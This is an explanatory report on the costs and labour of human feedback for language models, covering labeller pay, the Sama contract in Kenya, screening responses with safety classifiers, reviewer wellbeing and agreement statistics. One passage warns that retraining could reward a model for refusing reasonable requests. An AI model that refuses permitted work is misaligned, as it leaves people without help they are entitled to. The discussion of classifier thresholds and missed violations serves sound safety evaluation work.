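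Some projects cost far more than writing a single rubric. In what Mercor calls "world-building", a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants plays the staff of an invented business and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team uses the documents to create tasks that the model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers. One worker recalled 16-hour days in the first stage. At $100 an hour, five people working a 16-hour day would cost $8,000.

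Shortening the time limit saves money only if the work stays the same. When the retail expert's limit was cut to 3.5 hours, she turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then used another chatbot to make the text read less like AI. The customer had paid for a specialist's knowledge of retail, but the work it received was based partly on chatbots' guesses about what they would find hard.

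### The price of everything else in the training data

Developers can afford hundreds of dollars for a rubric partly because most of a model's training text costs them very little. In their position paper *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

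The cost of paying people to write a model's training text can be estimated like the label budget, by counting words instead of items. Kandpal and Raffel assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A dollar then buys about 470 words. Even so, the text would cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case they studied. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. Several datasets would cost more than $10 billion.

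Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low inputs. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, before printing. Using the $15 median from the US survey instead of $3.85 would almost quadruple every estimate.

But the cost of replacing a text is a poor guide to what a developer would pay for it. People had already written most of this material for other reasons, and a developer who had to buy it would use much less. Kandpal and Raffel use the figures to argue that companies should compensate writers, and they discuss the objection that an engineer who learns something from a blog post and earns a promotion owes the blogger nothing. Their estimates leave out preference labels and rubrics, but they show that a developer could not hire people to write everything a model learns from, so it has to spend its labour budget on the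 small part that existing text can't supply.

### Costs that labellers bear

Hourly pay often doesn't cover the time workers spend waiting for tasks, training or taking qualification tests. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for waiting. Training was unpaid for 26% of respondents and for 56% of independent contractors, and 53% of respondents received no pay for the tests that qualify them for a job.

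The median respondent was paid for 29 hours a week, earning $435 at $15 an hour. Counting eight unpaid hours of waiting, the effective wage falls to $11.76. If employers paid for that time at the same rate, labour costs would rise by 28%, and the $600,000 budget would become about $766,000.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questions on union members, then recruited 160 respondents through social media and worker networks and interviewed 15 of them. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The sample also includes search raters and content moderators, whose work differs from judging a model's responses, and some results are based on very few people. For example, only 22 respondents had worked out their effective pay, and 73% of them believed it had at some point fallen below the minimum wage. The survey is good evidence that US employers leave this time unpaid, but weaker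 evidence of how often they do so.

Time limits can also leave work unpaid. A Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. Of the 69% of respondents who had target times, more than half said they were often too short for accurate work. This should worry the customer too, because a labeller who loses money by reading carefully has a reason to guess. Others keep working for free. Chris, a television writer in the feature that 凤凰网 translated, stopped the timer while he read instructions and whenever he exceeded the limit. The developer's records and next budget would then understate how long the task takes.

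Work can also stop without warning. Mercor paused a project two days after one writer, Katya, joined it, and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less and required her to defeat the model as well as write the rubric. Account suspensions also interrupt work. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, who never received the $20 to $30 they had earned before the company suspended their account.

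The survey report includes no replies from the companies, but several have answered similar complaints elsewhere. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not address its specific questions. Data companies told Dzieza that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. Casilli reports in *New Report by AFP* that OpenAI told the news agency it acts when suppliers breach its contract terms.

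Google holds the suppliers responsible. After GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 contractors in 2025, a Google spokesperson said they worked for "GlobalLogic or their subcontractors, not Alphabet", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google fires over 200 AI contractors*. In a statement that Casilli reproduces, Google also said ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment.

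A customer's demands can shape a job even if Google is right about who the legal employer is. One GlobalLogic subcontractor recalled the head of Google rating projects telling workers that they would have no job unless they got their times down, because "we don't have this project yet".

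## Screening responses for harm

Harmful responses are rare in ordinary use, so a developer who pays people to read responses at random pays almost entirely for safe ones. If one response in 1,000 breaks the policy and each takes a minute to read, finding one violation takes about 17 hours and costs about $417 at $25 an hour. Developers therefore screen responses first with a safety classifier, a model, often a small one, that scores how likely each response is to break the policy. Responses that score above a chosen threshold go to a labeller, called a reviewer in this kind of work.

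### The procedure

1. Write the policy, with examples on both sides of each line. A rule about dangerous drug combinations might forbid naming an amount of sleeping pills to take with wine but allow an explanation of why the mixture is dangerous. It also has to settle borderline cases, such as a short story in which a character swallows a stated number of pills.
2. Run the classifier on every response and flag those above the threshold.
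3. Send the flagged responses to reviewers, who read them in context and record which rule, if any, each one breaks. Mixing in some unflagged responses stops reviewers from assuming that everything in the queue is suspicious.
4. Escalate the cases that reviewers can't settle to a specialist or to the policy's author. Each decision becomes a new example in the policy, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to ask.
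5. Read a random sample of the unflagged responses. Nothing else in the procedure can reveal what the classifier misses.
6. Retrain the classifier on the reviewers' decisions, including those from the random sample. A classifier retrained only on what it flagged will raise fewer false alarms, but it won't learn about kinds of violation it has never caught. The developer should keep part of the sample out of training to measure the new version.

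### Screening a million responses

Suppose a developer screens one million responses, 1 in 1,000 of which is a violation, using a classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 violations and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe responses. Reviewers therefore get 10,890 items, of which only 8% are violations. At a minute each, the queue takes about 180 hours and costs about $4,500, or $5 per violation found.

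If the developer skipped the reviewers and simply blocked everything flagged, it would block 11 safe responses for every harmful one.

The 100 missed violations lie among 989,110 unflagged responses, about one in 9,900. Reading responses at random is a slow way to find them or to show that few remain. If a share p of the unflagged responses are violations, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged responses are violations, reviewers must read about 30,000 of them and find no violations. This takes 500 hours and costs $12,500, nearly three times as much as reviewing everything the classifier flagged.

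A model whose true violation rate is just below the target will usually fail this test. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 responses has a 5% chance of containing no violations, while at 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%. Allowing one violation raises the required sample to about 47,000. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they miss one in five, finding none in 30,000 responses supports an upper limit of only 1 in 8,000.

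The same sample gives a rough estimate of what share of violations the classifier catches. If reviewers found three violations in 30,000 unflagged responses, the best estimate would be 99 missed violations in the whole pool, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 290. That share could then be anywhere from 76% to 98%.

### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more safe responses. The catch rates and false-flag rates below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

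| Threshold | Violations caught | Safe responses flagged | Items to review | Share that are violations | Review time | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,699 | 41% | 28 hours | 300 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8% | 182 hours | 100 |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 100,880 | 1% | 1,681 hours | 20 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle costs about $19 in review time for each extra violation caught, and lowering it from middle to low costs about $470. A developer might pay $470 to catch a response that helps someone build a weapon, but not to catch an insult, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each rule.

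The table also suggests where to look for missed violations. In this example, 80 of the 100 violations that the middle threshold misses score just below it, where about one response in 1,100 is a violation, compared with one in 45,000 among responses that score lower still. Reading extra responses from just below the threshold is therefore an efficient way to find new training examples, but counting them as part of the random sample would make missed violations look far more common than they are.

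### How well current classifiers perform

A catch rate of 90% is realistic for some tasks. The larger classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) caught 92.2% of harmful prompts on average, and 92.3% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. But this test covered users' prompts rather than model responses. The classifier also did worst on a set of toxic conversations, where harmless and abusive messages often use similar wording.

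Scores for responses are lower. They are usually given as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations caught). *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.3, and *GLiGuard* (2026) reports 82.7 on a smaller group of tests. Part of HaloGuard's drop comes from the newer version's harder task of judging a response while the model is still writing it. Its developers also used one decision rule for every test, since a classifier in real use can't know which dataset a response comes from. Setting the threshold separately for each test would have raised the score by about three points, so a buyer comparing classifiers should check whether their developers set thresholds that way.

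A developer can't put an F1 score into the arithmetic above, because F1 depends on the share of responses that are unsafe. That share ranges from 17% to 57% across HaloGuard 2.0's English tests. The classifier in the worked example would have an F1 of 94 on a test where half the responses are unsafe and 15 on the million responses, even with the same recall and false-flag rate on both. A developer needs those two rates separately, preferably measured on responses from its own product.

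The assumed 1% false-flag rate may be too low. The classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of harmless prompts that contained language associated with harm. At that rate, reviewers in the worked example would get 40,860 items, 2% of them violations. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such prompts, so the real rate is probably below 4%.

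Adding a second check doesn't avoid the trade-off. When GLiGuard also flagged any response it had assigned to a category of harm, F1 rose by 2.1 points on responses to deliberately harmful requests. But the extra false alarms slightly lowered scores on three other tests, and the average did not change.

### Why conversations are harder to screen than posts

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, note that social media moderators often have to decide on a post within 10 to 30 seconds. A chatbot conversation can run to thousands of words. At five minutes per item, the queue of 10,890 would take about 900 hours, five times the earlier estimate. Reviewers may also be reading a real user's private matters, which raises the problems described in the first section.

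Reviewers would work faster if they saw only the flagged response, but they would miss much of the harm. Suppose a user asks which entrance staff use at a certain hospital, when the night shift ends, and how to contact someone who has blocked their number. Each answer is harmless by itself, but together they could help a stalker. The rest of the conversation can also show that a response is harmless, for example when an alarming passage is part of a novel the user is drafting.

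Classifiers also have trouble with long conversations. In the medical chats tested in *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% on the first turn to 48.5% on the fourth. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that scores the risk of a whole conversation. It flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample when its threshold was chosen on one dataset, but none of about 1,000 when the threshold was chosen on another. A second detector in the paper wrongly flagged 12% or 20% of those conversations, depending on which version of the calibration data set the threshold. A developer who takes a threshold from someone else's data could therefore send reviewers far too many conversations or almost none.

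Reviewers without specialist training can't recognise some violations. A general contractor can recognise an insult but may pass a fluent answer that recommends an adult's dose of medicine for a child. Specialists are expensive even for a small part of the queue. If 5% of the flagged items go to specialists at $100 an hour, and each item takes ten minutes, the bill is about $9,100, twice the cost of a one-minute review of the whole queue. Even specialists may not give a clear answer, since psychiatrists disagree about responses on self-harm, as the next section explains.

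Even a useless refusal passes the safety check, so reviewers should also read a separate sample of refusals and mark those that turned down a reasonable request. Otherwise, each round of retraining would reward the model for avoiding harm without penalising it for being unhelpful.

### The Kenyan contract

A safety classifier has to learn from labelled examples of harm. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME magazine, describes how OpenAI obtained some of the examples for the classifier it built into ChatGPT. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text, much of it apparently from the internet, to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama's three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, but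 OpenAI did not pay the full amount because the work ended early.

Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allowed between two and four minutes for each. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama put the number at 70 passages per shift, which would allow nearly eight minutes for each. On either account, the work took longer than the minute per item assumed above.

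OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Most workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior staff who checked their labels could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said workers earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checks and team leaders.

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse that took place in front of a child. The workers were entitled to sessions with counsellors, but said these were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to work faster. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.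 OpenAI also said it had understood that Sama limited exposure to explicit material and let workers decline tasks without penalty.

The documents also show that a policy without borderline examples can leave workers unsure how to label a passage. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a rape victim's consent later became ambiguous counted as sexual violence. The document that recorded her question contained no answer, so anyone who met a similar passage afterwards would have had to guess, and the classifier would have learned from those guesses.

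Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI's instructions for a separate pilot project, which involved collecting images, had come to include illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers said their managers also mentioned bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

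### Lawsuits and worker organisation since then

The main court cases in Kenya concern that Facebook work, which involved images and video as well as text. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, is suing Meta and Sama over alleged human trafficking, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not try it because it is not registered there. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the employment court rejected that argument in February 2023, and the court of appeal dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, described three lawsuits against Meta in Kenya as ongoing in March 2026.

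The rulings matter more now that the supplier is closing. The news outlet WHIO reported in April 2026 that Sama planned to lay off 1,108 people after Meta ended a contract. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that the firm was winding down. Workers may recover little from a company in liquidation, so their chances of compensation could depend on whether courts hold the customer liable.

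Workers suing Scale AI have made similar complaints in American courts. They said they had to converse with a chatbot about suicide, poisoning and murder without adequate safeguards, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but said it warns workers about such topics in advance, lets them stop at any time and offers an anonymous support line. Such conversations may carry their own risks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that people who test models adversarially role-play with them and so help create the disturbing text, while a moderator only reads it.

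In May 2023, more than 150 content moderators for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Kenya, the first of its kind in Africa. Dawn reports that the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with 800 members, planned to publish a code of conduct for labelling platforms in October 2025. At that time, Kenya had no law on data annotation. Such codes are voluntary, and campaigners still want binding rules. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

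### How much distress the work causes

Most of the evidence on harm to reviewers comes from content moderators, who see images and video as well as text. It is a reasonable guide to the kinds of harm that reviewers of chatbot responses might suffer, but the rates could be quite different for people who only read text.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the cutoff for probable depression. The researchers also studied 19 moderators in the United States and found similar rates, 26.3% and 42.1%.

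Clinical interviews with the American group gave much lower figures than the questionnaires. Only one of the 19 moderators met the criteria for current PTSD, and three had a current mood disorder. None of the 26 data labellers and technical support workers in the comparison group had either. The moderators' PTSD symptoms were more severe on average, but still well below the level of a diagnosis. Questionnaire scores for PTSD and depression did not differ reliably between the groups, and 30.8% of the comparison group also scored above the cutoff for depression. The questionnaire figures are therefore better read as signs of distress than as counts of people with a disorder.

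The study also cannot show that the job caused the distress. More than half the American moderators had experienced major depression at some point, about twice the share in the comparison group, but nobody had assessed the moderators before they started.

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, a high response rate that makes it less likely that the most distressed people were overrepresented. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 34.6% in an earlier study that recruited anonymously online. The job evidently harms some people but suits others. Of the 89 people who had moved from customer support to moderation, half said the change had improved their wellbeing, perhaps because customer support is stressful too.

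### Which protections help

Limiting exposure is the most obvious protection, but the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that people who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between symptoms and daily hours spent on such content. The two results are compatible. Most of Gauthier's moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, perhaps because their employers set limits, so their exposure varied too little for an effect to show. Spence and DeMarco's result could also partly reflect existing distress, since people who are already distressed may find more of the content distressing.

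Limiting hours is also not enough, because the classifier's threshold determines how many violations a reviewer reads per hour. A reviewer who reads 480 items in an eight-hour day would see about 40 violations at the middle threshold and about 200 at the high one. A classifier that raises fewer false alarms saves the developer money but exposes each reviewer to more harmful text per day. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a similar shift across the industry, in which automation takes over routine labelling and leaves people with the most sensitive material. Employers should therefore cap the number of violations each reviewer reads, as well as the hours.

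Rotation spreads the same violations over more people. It reduces total harm only if reading the hundredth violation of the week hurts a person more than reading the tenth. This is plausible, but neither survey tested it. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends sharing out difficult tasks, setting daily limits and giving people a clear way to opt out as good practice, but does not measure the effects.

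The evidence that counselling helps is weak. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (distress from exposure to other people's suffering), but their general distress was not reliably lower. Still, 40% of respondents thought the service had improved their mental health. Those who worried about its confidentiality had markedly worse scores on every measure. An employer can address that worry fairly cheaply by using an outside provider that doesn't report to managers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that only 23% of American data workers had health cover from their employer, so few could get such help through their own insurance.

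A longer study examined training in coping skills but had no control group. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which ran the training and employed the researchers. Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, while burnout rose by about one point on a scale from 10 to 50. Only 131 people remained in the data at the last stage, and those who were struggling may have left. TaskUs also screens applicants for resilience, so its moderators might have remained fairly stable without the training.

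Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. Text is harder to blur because the reviewer has to read it, though software could hide the most graphic passages until the reviewer chooses to open them. Savio and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced moderators who saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks reported more stress, so pleasant distractions are less promising.

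An opt-out protects workers only if they can afford to use it. Sama's workers received a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material, on top of a basic salary of $170. When the OpenAI contract ended, most of them moved to other projects and lost the bonus. A worker who declined the material to protect their health would presumably have lost it too, so an employer who offers an opt-out should also guarantee the worker's pay.

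## Testing whether labels can be trusted

The simplest test of a label is to have someone else judge the same response without seeing the first label. If the two people often disagree, either one of them is making mistakes or the question has no single answer. Agreement shows only that the label is repeatable, because both people can make the same mistake.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Some of it is luck, since two people who chose between responses by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

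κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the labellers would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two labellers each choose response A half the time and agree on 73% of pairs. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. The agreement rate also gives an estimate of their accuracy, assuming that every pair has a right answer and that the labellers are equally accurate and make errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73, where a is each labeller's accuracy. This gives an accuracy of about 84%. If they share some errors, their true accuracy is lower.

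Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high, and this often happens in screening. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 responses, each marks 950 as safe, and they agree on 92%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Both marked 910 responses as safe, but they agreed on only 10 unsafe ones, and each flagged 40 that the other passed. The 92% comes almost entirely from responses both marked safe, so it is weak evidence that the reviewers can recognise a violation.

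In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), an AI judge and human annotators agreed on 83.3% of cases when looking for weasel words, but kappa was 0.211. The paper attributes the low kappa mainly to one label being much more common than the other. That is a fair explanation, but it also makes the 83.3% weak evidence of agreement on the rarer label. A developer who cares about rare violations should measure agreement on those separately, using a sample that contains plenty of them.

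Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between labellers as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Krippendorff considers data with an alpha below 0.67 too unreliable to support conclusions.

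For numerical ratings, the intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences in labellers' strictness and random error. An ICC of 0.27 means that about 27% of the variation comes from differences between the responses.

### What agreement looks like in practice

The 73% in the example is close to what OpenAI found when it built InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels OpenAI didn't train on, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had selected the first group using a screening test designed to find people who could spot harmful responses and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. The second group hadn't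 taken the test, so passing it evidently wasn't necessary for high agreement.

Anthropic reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, that implies about 75% accuracy for each. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. Anthropic spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing rather than filtering them on agreement, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. Although Anthropic told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Measuring agreement among crowdworkers would not have revealed this mistake, because many of them made it.

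In more recent work, agreement varies widely with the question. For *CompOrca* (2026), two annotators judged whether responses complied with a request and agreed on 96.7% of 150 examples, a kappa of 0.93. They had a written codebook with rules for awkward cases, such as requests that cannot be answered. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers judged which of two responses was more helpful, and kappa was 0.48. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 people rate how well AI assistants support users' agency. The alpha between each person's score and the average of the others was 0.32. These statistics aren't directly comparable, but it makes sense that people agree most when the question is narrow and the rules are explicit.

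### What majority voting can fix

A developer can reduce random errors by paying for several labels per item and taking the majority answer. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of items and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on about 78%.

| Accuracy of each labeller | Majority of three | Majority of five |
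|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 84% | 93% | 97% |

Returns from adding labels diminish quickly. When each label is 70% accurate, going from one label to three raises the accuracy of the majority vote by eight percentage points, and going from three to five adds five more.

The top row of the table matters most for safety and factual accuracy. If only 40% of labellers notice a plausible error in a response, a majority vote will usually miss it, and adding more votes makes a miss more likely. Voting cancels errors only when labellers make them independently and most labellers get the item right.

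The size of the majority also matters. If each labeller is right 70% of the time, a 3–2 majority is only as reliable as a single label, while a 5–0 majority is right 98.6% of the time. A developer who stores only the winning label loses this information.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 responses

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate responses to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the writer described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 responses. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and practising on examples. They then independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

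| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
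| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent. The ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores was poor on every factor and lowest on the three factors closest to safety.

The psychiatrists disagreed substantially on every topic, and somewhat more on the gravest ones. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on those that risked supporting self-harm. The lowest average was 0.46, on responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues stress suicide and self-harm, but the deviation was also 0.60 on responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD was modest, at 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

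Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of what makes a response good. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided active harm. B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. C, the strictest overall, emphasised cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about the reader.

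These approaches differed most on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A only required the response to suggest professional help and not pretend to be therapy. On average, A scored boundaries 1.69 points higher than C.

A gap like this can produce a negative alpha even if nobody disagrees about which responses are better. If one person always gave a score of 2, another always gave 3 and a third always gave 4, their alpha would be about −0.5. The −0.20 for boundaries is therefore good evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards, but not that they ranked the responses in opposite orders.

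Extrapolating from the overall ICC of 0.27 suggests that averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists would raise it to 0.75. Reaching the same level for boundaries alone would take 32 psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may not match any psychiatrist's actual judgment. A developer could therefore get a stable number without knowing what standard it represents.

They also doubt that longer training would help, because it might only teach the experts to conform. This seems right for some of the disagreement. B pointed out that raters have to imagine the person receiving the response, and "I might imagine a different person than you do". But the dispute over boundaries looks easier to resolve. A developer could ask whether the response says it comes from an AI, which all three could answer the same way, and then set a policy on whether it has to.

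Three raters are enough to show that qualified people with shared instructions can disagree this much, but too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists or to separate an approach from the personality of the one person who represents it. All three trained in the United States. Each rated each response only once, so we don't know how consistent each rater was. The paper also uses its harm scales inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results, high harm scores mean more harm. It is therefore unclear whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, found the responses the most dangerous or the safest.

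### Labellers who contradict themselves

Some people give different labels to the same response on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels, because a person who contradicts themselves may not have a preference to combine. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people's answers to the same political questions barely correlated over time.

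Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score responses out of 100. In 44 cases, the same person scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause.

- Non-attitudes (25 cases) are answers from people who have no view on the matter. One person scored a routine greeting, sent in reply to "Hello", as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
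- Constructed preferences (14 cases) are views that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- Measurement artefacts (4 cases) come from the task itself. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

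The researchers classed the one remaining case as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These proportions don't describe labels in general, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent and relied partly on the subject matter to infer the cause of each inconsistency.

A second analysis used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

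These inconsistencies don't average out as random noise would, because the less consistent half of the labellers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers, the majority judgement on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure would probably be lower for ordinary data, because PluriHarms focuses on prompts that divide people, where removing a few votes can change the result. It also doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so a consistency filter may favour harsh labellers as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Until someone tests this, a developer should compute the results with and without the inconsistent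 labellers and examine the items whose verdicts change.

A developer can't easily avoid this inconsistency by recruiting different people, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it, and it persisted among people who passed attention checks. Consistency checks also miss stable differences in how labellers interpret a term. If one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look reliable.

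### Whether to remove disagreement or keep it

Careless labels contain no information about the responses, so developers have good reason to remove them. But a careless labeller and a thoughtful dissenter can both have low agreement scores. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that developers who pursue high agreement end up removing people whose views differ from the majority's, and then mistake the resulting uniformity for quality.

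*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known data on this question. The team, led by Google researchers, had 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Safety experts also labelled every conversation. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations only the expert saw a problem, and in 4% only the majority did.

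The crowd and the experts must have applied different standards, or one group must have consistently missed something, because random error can't explain a gap of that size. With more than 100 independent votes per conversation, even labellers who were right only 70% of the time would almost never produce a wrong majority.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind individual labels in the same data. They listed what each conversation contained, such as a follow-up question from the model, and found simple rules that predicted when each labeller would call a conversation unsafe. They then compared these with rules learned from the expert labels and found several sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy.

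Some labellers misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the model's response was fine. Clearer instructions would fix this. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of challenging the user. The policy didn't settle whether this was acceptable, so the developer would need to rewrite it. Labellers also differed by age. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the model replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest, millennials tended to see a problem and older people tended not to. Training or a clearer policy could remove that difference only by favouring one group's view.

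The method only finds reasons why a labeller was stricter than the experts, because its rules can add unsafe labels but never remove them. It therefore reveals little about the much larger group of conversations that the experts labelled unsafe and the crowd labelled safe.

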